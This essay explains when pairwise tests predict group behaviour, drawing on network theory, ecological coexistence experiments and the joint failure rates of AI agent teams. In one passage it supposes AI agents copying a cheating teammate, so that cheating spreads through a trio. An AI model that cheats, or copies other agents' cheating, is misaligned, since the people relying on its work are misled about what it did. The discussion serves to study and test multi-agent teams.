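When all three are right, the three pair terms add up to 3, and the last term brings the total back to 1. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a unit that switches on when any two of three others are on. The paper attributes the last term to the way overlapping pairs combine, not to any group of three in the system's design. A third-order term in a voting team may therefore reflect only the voting rule, not how the agents treat each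 other.

Observing a team rarely settles whether its agents have a joint mechanism. A tester can get better evidence by intervening. For example, the tester can hold one reviewer's verdict constant, change the other's, and check whether the effect on the payment agent depends on what the first verdict is.

### Can a graph of pairs represent a group effect?

Every link in a graph joins two points. A hypergraph also allows links that join three or more, and many network scientists use hypergraphs to describe group interactions. Peixoto, Peel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graphs are maximally expressive for higher-order interactions* that hypergraphs are unnecessary for this. A link in a graph means only that one point can influence another. The rule that determines what a point does can depend on all its neighbours at once, so a graph with suitable rules can reproduce anything a hypergraph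 model does.

This is correct, but it does not mean pair tests are enough. Peixoto and colleagues themselves say the only unambiguously pairwise systems are those whose rules are sums of separate terms, each involving two points. A graph whose rules depend on several neighbours together is not pairwise in that sense.

Rommens and colleagues reply with two systems that share the same graph. In an agent version of their example, four agents are all linked to each other. In one system, the first agent acts only when the other three all approve. In the other, it acts when any two approve. If exactly two approve, the first agent acts only in the second system, although the six links are identical in both. The information about which agents matter together is therefore in the rule rather than the links. Moutuou (2026), in *Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics*, likewise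 concludes that graphs can reproduce the dynamics but may lose the explicit grouping.

Rommens and colleagues also prove that redrawing a system cannot lower the order of its interactions. If a response to three agents were a sum of terms that each depend on at most two of them, every term would cancel in the alternating sum that defines the third-order dividend. So if the dividend is not zero, the response cannot be written as such a sum, whether the system is drawn as a graph or a hypergraph. The proof assumes that the variables and the scale of the outcome stay the same.

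In their second argument, Peixoto and colleagues change how the inputs enter. If three agents contribute *x*, *y* and *z*, each either 0 or 1, then *x* + 2*y* + 4*z* gives a different number from 0 to 7 for each of the eight combinations. A table with eight entries can turn that number into any result, so the inputs enter only as a sum of individual terms. Peixoto and colleagues acknowledge that the table may be arbitrarily complex and that this trick cannot be used to decide whether an interaction is of high or low order.

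A tester who has run the empty team, each agent alone and each pair has seven of the table's eight entries, but still lacks the one for the trio.

Rommens and colleagues show that the interaction is still present in a smaller case, where a task succeeds only when exactly one of two agents acts. The result is 0 if neither agent acts, 1 if either acts alone, and 0 if both act. If the agents contributed separately, the results for neither and both would add up to the same total as the results for each alone, but the totals are 0 and 2. Unlike the interaction in the doubling error rate, this one remains under every change of scale that keeps success and failure distinct.

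Pérez-Reche describes a way to make every link pairwise by adding a variable. For three agents with two possible outputs each, this variable would be a coordinator that records all three outputs. Each agent would then connect only to the coordinator, but the coordinator would need eight possible states, one for each combination of outputs. *When higher-order interactions matter* (2026) distinguishes reductions like this, which move the complexity elsewhere, from those that remove the group interaction without loss.

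A pairwise model can sometimes capture a group effect without losing anything. For something that spreads through groups, such as an infection or a bad practice, Pérez-Reche reports an exact condition for this, which is that the rate at which a group passes it on is proportional to the number of members who already have it. If one cheating teammate leads an agent to cheat at a certain rate and two teammates double that rate, pair tests provide enough information to forecast what happens in the trio. But if the agent ignores one cheating teammate and copies two, cheating can spread in the trio even though no pair test shows any spread.

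## How can a third species change what happens between two?

Many ecologists describe a community as the sum of the interactions between its pairs of species. Wootton (1994) explains in *Putting the Pieces Together* that this works only if the interaction between two species stays the same whatever other species are present.

### A community built from pairs

The usual starting point is the Lotka–Volterra model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s. For each species *i*,

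d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = *N*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*N*ⱼ)

*N*ᵢ is the density of species *i*, such as the number of plants per square metre, and d*N*ᵢ/d*t* is how fast it changes over time *t*. The part in brackets is the growth rate per individual. It equals *r*ᵢ when the species is rare and has no competitors, and each unit of density of species *j* lowers it by *A*ᵢⱼ. The sum includes species *i* itself because crowding by its own kind also slows growth, and *A*ᵢᵢ measures this self-limitation. A negative *A*ᵢⱼ means that species *j* helps species *i*.

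Suppose three species all have growth rates and self-limitation terms of 1, so each species alone settles at a density of 1. Species 1 competes with both species 2 and species 3, with a coefficient of 0.6 in each direction. Species 2 and 3 do not compete with each other.

Two species coexist in this model if each can increase when it is rare and the other's density has settled. When a few individuals of species 1 arrive among species 2, they grow at a rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Species 2 grows at the same rate when it is rare among species 1, so both persist, at a density of 0.625 each. Species 1 and 3 also settle at 0.625 each, and species 2 and 3 settle at 1 each, so every pair coexists.

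When species 2 and 3 are both present, however, species 1 has a growth rate of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 when rare, and it dies out. It dies out even if it starts at a higher density. All three growth rates would be zero only if species 1 had a density of −0.71, which is impossible.

An ecologist who recorded only whether each pair coexisted would have expected all three species to survive. Measuring how strongly the species in each pair competed would have been enough to predict the extinction exactly.

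Pair outcomes can also wrongly suggest that species can't coexist. In rock-paper-scissors competition, three species can coexist even though no two of them can alone, as Saavedra and colleagues (2017) note. Suppose each species suffers competition of 1.3 from one of the others and 0.5 from the third. In any pair, the weaker species' growth rate when rare is 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, so it dies out. With all three present, the third species suppresses each species' strongest competitor, and all three settle at an abundance of about 0.36. The pairwise competition strengths again predict this result correctly.

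### Changing numbers or changing effects

*Beyond pairwise mechanisms of species coexistence in complex communities* (Levine, Bascompte and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two processes that need at least three competitors. One is the interaction chain, in which one species affects another by changing the numbers of a third, while each individual's effect on its competitors stays the same. This happens in the first example above, where species 3 has no direct effect on species 2, but its arrival raises species 2 from 0.625 to 1 by helping to drive out species 1.

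In a higher-order interaction, a third species changes the effect that each individual of one species has on another. The model then needs an extra term:

d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = *N*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*N*ⱼ − Σ *B*ᵢⱼₖ*N*ⱼ*N*ₖ)

The new sum counts each pair of other species, *j* and *k*, once. *B*ᵢⱼₖ is the joint effect of the two on species *i*, beyond their separate effects, and a negative value again means that they help species *i*. Each unit of species *j* now lowers the growth rate of species *i* by *A*ᵢⱼ + *B*ᵢⱼₖ*N*ₖ, which depends on how much of species *k* is present. The extra term is zero when species *k* is absent, so experiments on only two species cannot measure *B*ᵢⱼₖ.

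The table shows the growth rate of species 1 when it is rare, in the first example and in a modified version. In the modified version, each of the other species competes less strongly with species 1, at 0.4, but they also have a joint effect of 0.3 on it.

| Species already settled | Competition 0.6, no joint effect | Competition 0.4, joint effect 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Species 2 only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
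| Species 3 only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both, predicted from pair strengths | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both, actual | −0.2 | −0.1 |

In the second case, even perfect measurements of the pairs predict that species 1 will survive, but it dies out.

A predator can cause both kinds of effect at once. If it eats herbivores, the plants benefit through a chain, because there are fewer herbivores to eat them. The surviving herbivores may also hide more and feed less, so each does less damage. Stefano Allesina's *For ecological interactions, 3 ≫ 2* cites experiments by Peacor and Werner (2001) as evidence of this second effect.

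*Coexistence in diverse communities with higher-order interactions* (Gibbs, Levin and Levine, 2022) describes an idealised case with three plants. One has shallow roots, one has deep roots, and the third can adjust its root depth. The adjustable plant suffers little from either neighbour alone because it can move its roots out of the way, but when both are present it has no free depth to move to. Joint effects can also be helpful. For example, one bacterium can protect a second from an antibiotic produced by a third by breaking the antibiotic down. In the first column of the table, a joint effect of −0.3 would raise the final growth rate from −0.2 to 0.1 and save species 1.

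Inouye and Stinchcombe (2001), in *Relationships between ecological interaction modifications and diffuse coevolution*, point out that separate experiments on pairs can predict chains, but predicting changes in the effect per individual requires experiments with all the species involved. They add that the two kinds of effect can be hard to tell apart in the field.

### Apparent three-way effects

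*Higher Order Interactions in Ecological Communities* (Billick and Case, 1994) gives two reasons why an experiment may detect a higher-order interaction even if no third species changes how two others interact. The statistical test may rest on a wrong assumption about how species interact, or the experimenter may have left out a variable.

Shared food can produce both problems. Pérez-Reche analyses consumers that affect each other only by eating the same resources. The simplest version has one food, with supply, decay and feeding rates all equal to 1. If the food level adjusts quickly, it settles at 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the total density of consumers. A newcomer therefore finds a food level of 1 with no competitors, 1/2 with one competitor at a density of 1, and 1/3 with two at that density. Each competitor alone lowers the level by 1/2, so adding the two reductions predicts a level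 of 0 instead of the actual 1/3.

An ecologist who tracks only the consumers needs interaction terms of every order, including three-way terms, to describe this. Adding the food as a variable makes every interaction pairwise, as with the coordinator that recorded three agents' outputs.

In this case, a pair test at double density would also have revealed the curve, because one competitor at a density of 2 leaves the same third of the food as two competitors at a density of 1 each. Inouye and Stinchcombe recommend testing at several densities for this reason. The simplest experiment compares a plant with herbivore A, the same plant with herbivore B, and the plant with both. The last treatment has more herbivore species but also more herbivores in total, and either could explain a difference in the results.

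Watching a whole community without disturbing it may not show whether it has three-way effects either. In *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight*, Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026) simulated communities with known three-way effects and fitted a pair-only model to the population records, which had no measurement error. In a community of a predator, its prey and a competitor of the prey, the fitted model tracked all three populations almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.99, but it wrongly made the prey's competitor a predator of the predator.

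In a similar community with somewhat different coefficients, the three-way effects were easy to detect. The real populations kept cycling, while the fitted model predicted that the predator and its prey would die out. Three-way coefficients made up about 18% of the total interaction strength in both communities, so their size alone did not determine whether they could be detected. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues warn that a pair model that fits well may still fail when an invading species or other disturbance pushes the community outside the range of the recorded data.

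### Do three-way effects help species coexist?

Pair effects alone seem to make diverse communities fragile. In 1972 Robert May showed that a large community with random pair effects is almost certainly unstable unless σ√(*NC*) is below 1, where σ is the strength of the interactions, *N* the number of species and *C* the share of possible links that exist. With σ at 0.2 and half the links present, the limit is 50 species. Real communities can have many more species than such limits allow, so some ecologists proposed that higher-order interactions stabilise them.

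*Higher-order interactions stabilize dynamics in competitive network models* (Grilli, Barabás and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known support for this. It models a forest with a fixed number of trees. Whenever a tree dies, two randomly chosen seedlings compete for the gap, and *H*ᵢⱼ is the probability that a seedling of species *i* beats one of species *j*. The surviving species rise and fall in endless cycles. Even slight differences between species in death rates or seed production end these cycles and leave one species dominant.

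Grilli and colleagues then let three seedlings compete, the first against the second and the winner against the third. If *x*ᵢ is the proportion of trees that belong to species *i*, it changes as

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ [Σ (2*H*ᵢⱼ*H*ᵢₖ + *H*ᵢⱼ*H*ⱼₖ + *H*ᵢₖ*H*ₖⱼ) *x*ⱼ*x*ₖ − 1]

The sum runs over all choices of *j* and *k*. The first product covers contests in which *i* beats both rivals, and the other two cover those in which one rival eliminates the other and then loses to *i*. The balance point is the same as with two seedlings, but the forest now settles there from any starting mix that includes every species, and small differences between species no longer destroy the balance.

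Suppose three tree species beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, and half the trees are rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. When two seedlings compete for each gap, rock wins 50% of the gaps and keeps its share of the forest. When three compete, rock wins 46.9%, so its share shrinks towards the balance point of one third.

In this forest, higher-order interactions do not prevent pairwise prediction, because every number in the equation comes from *H*, which an experimenter can measure in contests between two seedlings. The forecaster also has to know how many seedlings compete for each gap, which can't be learned from those contests.

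Other models give less encouraging results. Gibbs and colleagues (2022) drew growth rates, pair effects and three-way effects at random, ran the extended Lotka–Volterra model and counted the surviving species. The more the three-way effects varied, the fewer species survived, because some species drew much worse combinations than others. Communities with more species also tolerated less variation before their first extinction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, quadrupling the number of species halves the tolerable variation in pair effects and cuts the tolerable variation in three-way effects to a quarter.

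This contradicts Bairey, Kelsic and Kishony (2016), in *High-order species interactions shape ecosystem diversity*, who found that adding species made communities less tolerant of random pair effects but not of three-way effects. Gibbs and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models measure abundance. Bairey's model tracks proportions that add up to 1. With ten species, the average proportion is 0.1 and the product of two is about 0.01. With a hundred species, the product is about 0.0001, so each three-way effect weakens as species are added. In the Lotka–Volterra model, densities have no fixed total, so the effects don't weaken in this way.

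The forest model also uses proportions, but its three-way effects follow from the same probabilities as the pair effects instead of being random. A later paper by Gibbs and colleagues, *When can higher-order interactions produce stable coexistence?* (2024), suggests that such a link matters. They chose three-way effects that would hold every species at a specified density, and found that the resulting balance was often unstable. Weak or helpful pair effects made stability more likely, and correlations between pair and three-way effects allowed robust coexistence even among many species.

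The average strength of three-way effects also influences how many species survive. In the 2022 model, when these effects varied widely, making them more harmful on average could increase the number of survivors. If they are only mildly harmful on average, a few species will by chance help each other strongly, multiply without limit and crowd out the rest. More harmful effects make this less likely. But when Gibbs and colleagues made the joint effect level off at high densities, as they think it probably does in nature, more harmful effects reduced the number of survivors.

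Three-way effects are also not enough to stabilise a community when its species differ a lot. *Towards a less spherical cow* (2025) combines pairwise and three-way interactions in a model of competing species and finds that differences between species weaken the stabilising effect. Levine and colleagues had already cautioned that higher-order interactions might destabilise communities, and that ecologists knew too little to judge how important these interactions are in nature.

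In the ordinary model, some patterns of pair effects rule out stable coexistence whatever their exact strengths, for example when every species needs the others' help to survive. Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* that, for any growth rates and pair effects, one can construct higher-order terms that allow all the species to coexist stably, at least after small disturbances. These terms may be unlike anything in nature, but the proof means that pair measurements alone cannot rule out coexistence. Ruling it out also requires independent reason to think that the higher-order terms are small or take a particular form.

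## How well did pair experiments predict whole ecological communities?

Biologists have directly tested how much three-way effects spoil forecasts in real communities. They grow species in pairs, use the results to forecast what a larger group will do, and then grow that group. Many of these tests use bacteria, which go through dozens of generations in two weeks.

### A survival rule for soil bacteria

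In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) worked with eight species of soil bacteria. They mixed species in a liquid with two food sources, let them grow for 48 hours, and moved one part in 1,500 to fresh liquid. After five of these cycles, or about fifty generations, they spread the culture on plates and counted the colonies, which look different for each species.

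Friedman and colleagues' forecasting rule needs only the outcome of each pair. It predicts that species that all coexist with each other in pairs will survive, and that any species excluded by one of the survivors will go extinct. For example, if A coexists with both B and C, but B drives out C, the rule predicts that A and B will survive and C will die out.

In three-species groups, the rule correctly predicted whether a species survived roughly 90% of the time. Always guessing "survives" would have been right 72% of the time, so the rule avoided nearly two-thirds of the mistakes that guess would have made. The 72% comes from the supplement to *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, which lists the results of all 56 possible trios. Two trios varied between repeats, and in a third the survivors depended on the starting mix. In the other 53 trios, species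 survived in 114 of 159 cases.

Measuring how fast each species grew by itself could not have replaced the pair tests. Faster growers won more often, but even when the two growth rates were very different, the slower species was about as likely to coexist with the faster one as to die out.

Pair results predicted larger groups less accurately. For groups of seven and eight species, Friedman and colleagues reached a similar accuracy only after adding the results of the three-species tests. Eight species can form only nine groups of seven or eight, so this is limited evidence about how fast accuracy falls. *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology* also notes that the rule loses predictive value as communities grow. In a seven-species community of bacteria on duckweed, a small floating plant, pair results also could not predict some properties of the whole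 community, but adding trio results gave an acceptable forecast of its make-up.

With eight species, testing every trio as well as every pair raises the number of tests from 28 to 84. That is about half the number of groups of four or more (163) that the results might help forecast.

The rule ignores how strongly species compete, so it would wrongly predict that all three species survive in the earlier example, where two mild competitors together drive out a third. Friedman and colleagues therefore had reason to expect better predictions from the Lotka–Volterra model, which they fitted to growth curves from single species and pairs and used to simulate the larger groups. The model did no better than the rule, either for trios or for groups of seven and eight. The measured strengths of competition may have been too imprecise, or the model may have left something out.

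An accuracy of 90% would also be less useful if failures were rare. Extinctions made up 28% of the outcomes in these trios. If only 2% of AI teams failed, a forecaster who always predicted success would be right 98% of the time but would never identify a failing team.

### When conditions change

*Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* applied the same rule to three species, labelled Ea, Pci and Pv, at several dilution factors. Stronger dilution removes more cells at each transfer, which acts like a higher death rate. At the weakest dilution, a factor of 10, Ea and Pci coexisted as a pair, but Pv drove out either one when paired with it. As the rule predicted, only Pv survived when all three were grown together. At a factor of 1,000, the winner between Pci and Pv depended on the starting mix, and the trio also had two possible end states. The rule failed for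 the trio only at a factor of 100,000, where it did not predict the extinction of Pci.

The pair outcomes changed with the dilution, so pair results from one setting would have given wrong forecasts in another. The rule predicted well because the researchers had tested the pairs in each setting.

*Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* describes feeding live worms all 20 possible trios from a set of six bacteria. A worm's gut is a less controlled environment than a test tube, but pair results still predicted the gut communities, while results for single species did not. Complete exclusion occurred in only three trios, so guessing that every species would survive would have been mostly right. Proportions are harder to forecast. In one trio, the three species made up 55%, 42% and 3% of the bacteria.

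Pair tests can also go out of date as species evolve. *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales* (Meroz, Tovi and colleagues, 2021) followed 87 communities of two or three species for about 400 generations. The proportions of the species typically changed, so an old pair test would have been a poor guide to the evolved trios. But the changes in trios were consistent with those in pairs that had evolved together, so pairs that had evolved for as long as the trios were still informative.

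In another experiment, a community of six species could settle into four stable states, each dominated by a different species. *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* reports that in all six pairings of the four dominant species, whichever species started at 99% drove out the other. This matches the four states of the full community. But the researchers chose these species because they already knew which ones dominated, so the pair tests explain the four states but did not predict them.

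### Forecasting how much grows

Two studies tested predictions of the amount of growth, which is harder to predict than survival. *Experimental evidence rejects pairwise modelling approach to coexistence in plant communities* (Dormann and Roxburgh, 2005) used pairs of plants to calibrate the Lotka–Volterra model, then forecast biomass and coexistence in six three-species mixtures and one seven-species mixture. The results differed significantly from the forecast in five of the six three-species mixtures and in the seven-species mixture.

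Chance alone would rarely produce a statistically significant difference. Such a difference can still be small, and it does not mean that a species unexpectedly died out, so this result is not directly comparable with the 90% accuracy for bacteria. Dormann and Roxburgh came closer to the measured results by adding a coefficient for joint effects. Pair tests cannot supply that coefficient, so predictions from pair tests alone remain no more accurate.

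A total is easier to forecast than each species' share of it. Fort (2017), in *Quantitative predictions from competition theory with incomplete information on model parameters*, forecast a mixture's relative yield total. To calculate this total, you divide each species' yield in the mixture by its yield alone and add up the results. Fort's formula for *S* species is

relative yield total = *S* / (1 + (*S* − 1)*a*)

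where *a* is the average strength of competition between species in pairs. If *a* is 0, the species do not compete and the total is *S*. If *a* is 1, they compete with each other as strongly as with their own kind and the total is 1.

Fort compared the formula with 77 published experiments and reported errors of 10% or less in 76% of them. But 52 of the experiments had only two species, and Fort calculated both the forecast and the actual total for those from the same yields, so the 25 experiments with more species are the real test of the formula. The table also shows how often the formula came closer to the actual total than a constant guess of 1, which would mean that mixing species brings no gain.

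| Species in the mixture | Experiments | Formula within 10% | Formula closer than a guess of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | about 50 | not a separate test |
| 3 or 4 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 to 32 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

For three or four species, the guess was usually more accurate than the formula. The formula was much more useful for the larger mixtures, all plants, where the totals were well above 1. In a Swiss grassland experiment with 32 species, Fort had results for ten species grown alone and seven pairs, out of 528 possible single-species and pair experiments. These gave an average competition strength of 0.35 and a forecast of 2.70, compared with a measured total of 3.05. A few pair tests can give a fair idea of a large group's total output, but not of which species will do badly.

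### Stable communities with incompatible pairs

In *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, Chang, Bajić and colleagues started instead with 12 stable communities of bacteria and ran hundreds of contests between pairs of species from the same community. Many of these species could not coexist as a pair. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, report that in experiments of this kind as many as 60 to 70% of the pairs in a stable community fail to coexist without the other species.

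For such a community, the survival rule would predict many extinctions that never happened. Alvaro Sanchez, one of the researchers, says in CNB-CSIC's *microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts* that the experiments ruled out rock-paper-scissors competition as the explanation. The species had a clear ranking, and those that were most abundant in the community also tended to win in pairs. The pair tests could therefore help predict which species would be common, even though they did not correctly predict which would survive.

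Every species in the sample had already survived in its community, so the experiment could find pairs that fail inside a group that works, but not groups that fail even though all their pairs work. The second case is more worrying for someone testing AI teams.

Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi show that a stable community can contain pairs of species that could not coexist alone, even without three-way effects. They simulated communities from pools of 80 species that affected each other only in pairs. When competition was strong and varied enough, most of the stable communities contained at least one such pair.

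A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose species A, B and C all have growth rates and self-limitation terms of 1. Each unit of A lowers B's growth rate by 1.2, and each unit of B lowers A's by 0.2. If A has settled at a density of 1, B has a growth rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 when rare and dies out. Adding C, which lowers A's growth rate by 0.6 per unit and has no other effects, keeps A scarce enough for B to survive. The three settle at densities of about 0.26, 0.68 and 1. The survival rule would wrongly predict B's extinction because A excludes B and coexists with C. The pair strengths correctly predict that all three survive.

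Pair strengths are harder to use in larger communities because a small error in measuring them can cause a large error in the forecast. A community's condition number describes how much the calculation can magnify these errors. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi simulated errors of about 10% in the pair strengths. About half of the groups they forecast to coexist did so when the condition number was 5, but only 15% did when it was 20.

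Long chains of effects also make individual pair results harder to interpret. When many species compete strongly, one species can harm another directly but help it more by suppressing its other competitors. The result of testing the two as a pair is then a poor guide to whether either benefits from the other's presence in the community.

### When a companion changes the contest

Some failures do involve three-way effects. Mickalide and Kuehn (2019), in *Higher-Order Interaction between Species Inhibits Bacterial Invasion of a Phototroph-Predator Microbial Community*, describe experiments with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a single-celled alga, and a ciliate, which is a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. The bacterium can establish itself with either the alga or the ciliate alone, but not with both.

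Invasions failed even when resources were available, according to an abstract for a talk on the work, *Higher order interaction inhibits bacterial invasion of a producer-predator microbial community*. They failed because the alga disrupted the bacteria's defence against the ciliate. With only the ciliate present, the bacteria form clumps that protect them from being eaten. The alga inhibits clumping, but the bacteria can survive without clumps when there is no predator. When the alga and the ciliate are both present, the bacteria lose their protection and the ciliate eats them.

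Counting survivors in the pair tests could not have revealed this danger, and repeating the same tests would have given the same reassuring result. A researcher who also looked at how the bacteria survived might have predicted the danger, because the bacteria visibly clump when paired with the ciliate but not when paired with the alga.

A third species can also reduce competition between two others. *Higher-order interactions shape microbial interactions as microbial community complexity increases* describes a fungus that eased competition for amino acids and lactate between *E. coli* and another bacterium. The fungus probably eased competition for amino acids by releasing them when it digested proteins, but it is unclear how it eased competition for lactate.

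*Higher-Order Interactions Dampen Pairwise Competition in the Zebrafish Gut Microbiome* also finds weaker competition in larger groups than pair experiments would predict. It counts any mismatch between a pairwise model and the data as a higher-order interaction. The researchers tried several pairwise models, so the result is unlikely to be explained by a single crude model.

Pair tests can still predict combined effects that are not additive if the forecaster uses a rule other than addition. In *Competitive interactions between culturable bacteria are highly non-additive*, Baichman-Kass, Song and Friedman used thousands of communities to measure how several bacteria together affect the growth of another. The strongest effect tended to mask the others. For example, if one competitor cuts a species' growth by 60% and another cuts it by 30%, the two together might cut it by about 60%. A forecaster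 could then use the strongest effect found in pair tests as the prediction for the group.

Forecasts based on the strongest single competitor become less accurate as competitors are added. A published review of the paper compares two forecasts for the joint effect of three competitors. The typical error was 0.63 when the forecast used the strongest effect of any one competitor, and 0.57 when it used the strongest joint effect of any two. The second forecast is slightly better, but it requires tests with three species, the two competitors and the one they affect. The reviewers also warn that the single-competitor forecasts were significantly worse for three competitors than for two, and might keep getting worse in more diverse communities.

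### Fits to field data

Ecologists can seldom grow every pair of wild species separately, so they fit models to the communities they find. Mayfield and Stouffer (2017) used the neighbours of plants in natural communities to model how many seeds each plant produced. The models explained much more of the variation when they included higher-order terms.

A model with more terms can fit the data better without forecasting better, because the extra terms may match noise. With ten neighbouring species, a model needs ten terms for their separate effects on a plant and another 45 for the joint effects of each pair. Some statistical methods penalise a model for each extra term, which reduces the risk of fitting noise. A more direct check is to fit the model to some plots and forecast others, preferably including plots with more species than those used for fitting.

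Pair outcomes calculated from fitted models are uncertain too. Armitage (2024) reanalysed a study by Van Dyke and colleagues, who had combined a drought experiment with competition models and projected major shifts in which annual plants could coexist. The conclusions depended strongly on the choice of competition model. When Armitage included the uncertainty in the fitted parameters in the forecasts, most of the predicted shifts had relatively weak support. A forecaster who treats calculated pair outcomes as observations will be too confident about the larger group.

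### Which conditions favoured pairs?

Pair experiments predicted survival best in groups of three, but other factors besides group size mattered too. Dormann and Roxburgh's forecasts mostly failed even with three species. They forecast biomass, and a biomass forecast can be moderately wrong even when a survival forecast is right. Their plants may also have interacted in more complicated ways than the bacteria did. Because the two studies differ in both respects, we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered more.

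Predicting a community's total output may not require knowing the fate of each member. Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues (2024) found that simple statistical models can predict how adding a species will change what a microbial community does, and that these models can be interpreted in terms of pair interactions. This agrees with Fort's results for large plant mixtures. Predicting the total is less helpful when one member's failure matters, because a good total can hide that failure.

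The environment matters more to some groups than to others. Sulheim, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species* that the same four bacteria coexisted in 31 environments with different food sources, partly because they fed on each other's waste products. In the dilution experiments, however, the same set of species had different survivors in different settings. A forecaster cannot assume which kind of group they have, so pair tests should at least cover the conditions in which the group will live.

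The case for measuring pair strengths instead of only pair outcomes is mostly theoretical so far. Using strengths can correct a wrong forecast based on outcomes alone, as in the example of A, B and C, but it did not improve the forecasts for soil bacteria. Measuring strengths is most likely to be worth the extra work when the group is small, the measurements are precise and the forecaster has reason to trust the formula that combines them.

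## Do pair statistics reveal how often all agents fail together?

The agents in many AI teams answer separately and never affect one another. An important measure for such a team is the joint failure rate, which is how often every member is wrong on the same task. No vote or other way of choosing among the members' answers can produce a right answer on those tasks, because there isn't one to choose. Pair tests show how often any two members are wrong together, but they do not determine how often all of them are.

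### Three agents that look independent

Suppose each of three agents is wrong on 10% of tasks, and the errors of any two are independent, so each pair is wrong together on 1% of tasks. Even a tester who knew these rates exactly could not tell which column of the following table described the team.

| In 1,000 tasks | Lowest joint failure | Full independence | Highest joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
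| All three wrong | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| None wrong | 730 | 729 | 720 |

In every column, each agent is wrong 100 times and each pair is wrong together 10 times. All three agents can be wrong together at most 1% of the time, because each pair is also wrong whenever all three are. Any rate from 0 to 1% is consistent with these counts. If the agents fail independently, the rate is 0.1%.

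A team whose agents all fail together more often can still make fewer majority errors. The earlier formula for a majority vote gives the majority's failure rate as the sum of the three pair rates, here 3%, minus twice the joint failure rate. The majority is therefore wrong on 30 tasks in the first column, 28 in the second and 10 in the third. The third team has the highest joint failure rate but the fewest majority errors because its overlapping errors all fall on the same ten tasks.

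If the team needs only one right answer, the order is reversed. Suppose three agents each write a program, and automatic tests show which programs work. The team then fails only when all three agents fail, which happens 0, 1 or 10 times in the three columns. In a pipeline where one error ruins the result, the columns hardly differ, with 270, 271 and 280 failures. A tester therefore has to know how the team combines its answers to judge whether an overlap among three agents is harmful.

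The uncertainty grows with team size. For ten agents with the same individual and pair rates, the joint failure rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. If all ten failed independently, it would be one in ten billion.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pair results do not determine the joint failure rate of three or more models. In the proof's example, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. All three might never fail together, or might do so on a quarter of tasks. Chen notes that the mathematics is classical and applies it to systems that vote, send each question to one chosen model, or pass hard questions on to a stronger model. Their accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the joint failure rate.

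### When some tasks defeat everyone

In practice, agents' errors usually overlap because some tasks are hard for all of them. The common-shock model is a simple way to describe this. A share *p* of tasks defeats every agent, and on the remaining tasks each agent errs independently with probability *a*. For *m* agents,

joint failure rate = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*ᵐ

Suppose *p* is 0.05 and *a* is 0.2. Each agent then errs on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% of tasks. Two agents are wrong together on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8%, compared with 5.8% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. Despite this low correlation, all the agents fail together on about 5% of tasks, whether there are ten of them or a hundred.

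For two agents, the error rates and the correlation do determine the joint failure rate exactly. If the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the correlation is *r*, it is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r* √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

In the example, this gives 0.058 + 0.030 = 0.088. The first term depends only on how often each agent errs, so lowering the correlation may help less than hoped. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, choosing models from different families rather than the same one cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the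 correlation again fell.

For three or more agents, a forecaster has to add an assumption about how the pair results fit together. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which gives each agent a hidden score on every task, drawn from a bell curve. The agent errs if its score falls below a cut-off. The forecaster sets each cut-off to match the agent's measured error rate, then adjusts the correlation between two agents' hidden scores until the model reproduces how often both are wrong. This adjusted value is called the tetrachoric correlation. In the example it is about 0.29, higher than the 0.17 between the errors themselves, because reducing continuous scores to "right" or "wrong" weakens the correlation.

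The forecaster can then use every pair's correlation to calculate how often all the scores fall below their cut-offs at once. The table compares that forecast with the true rate in the common-shock example.

| Agents | True joint failure rate | Gaussian copula forecast | Forecast assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
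| 10 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.00006% |

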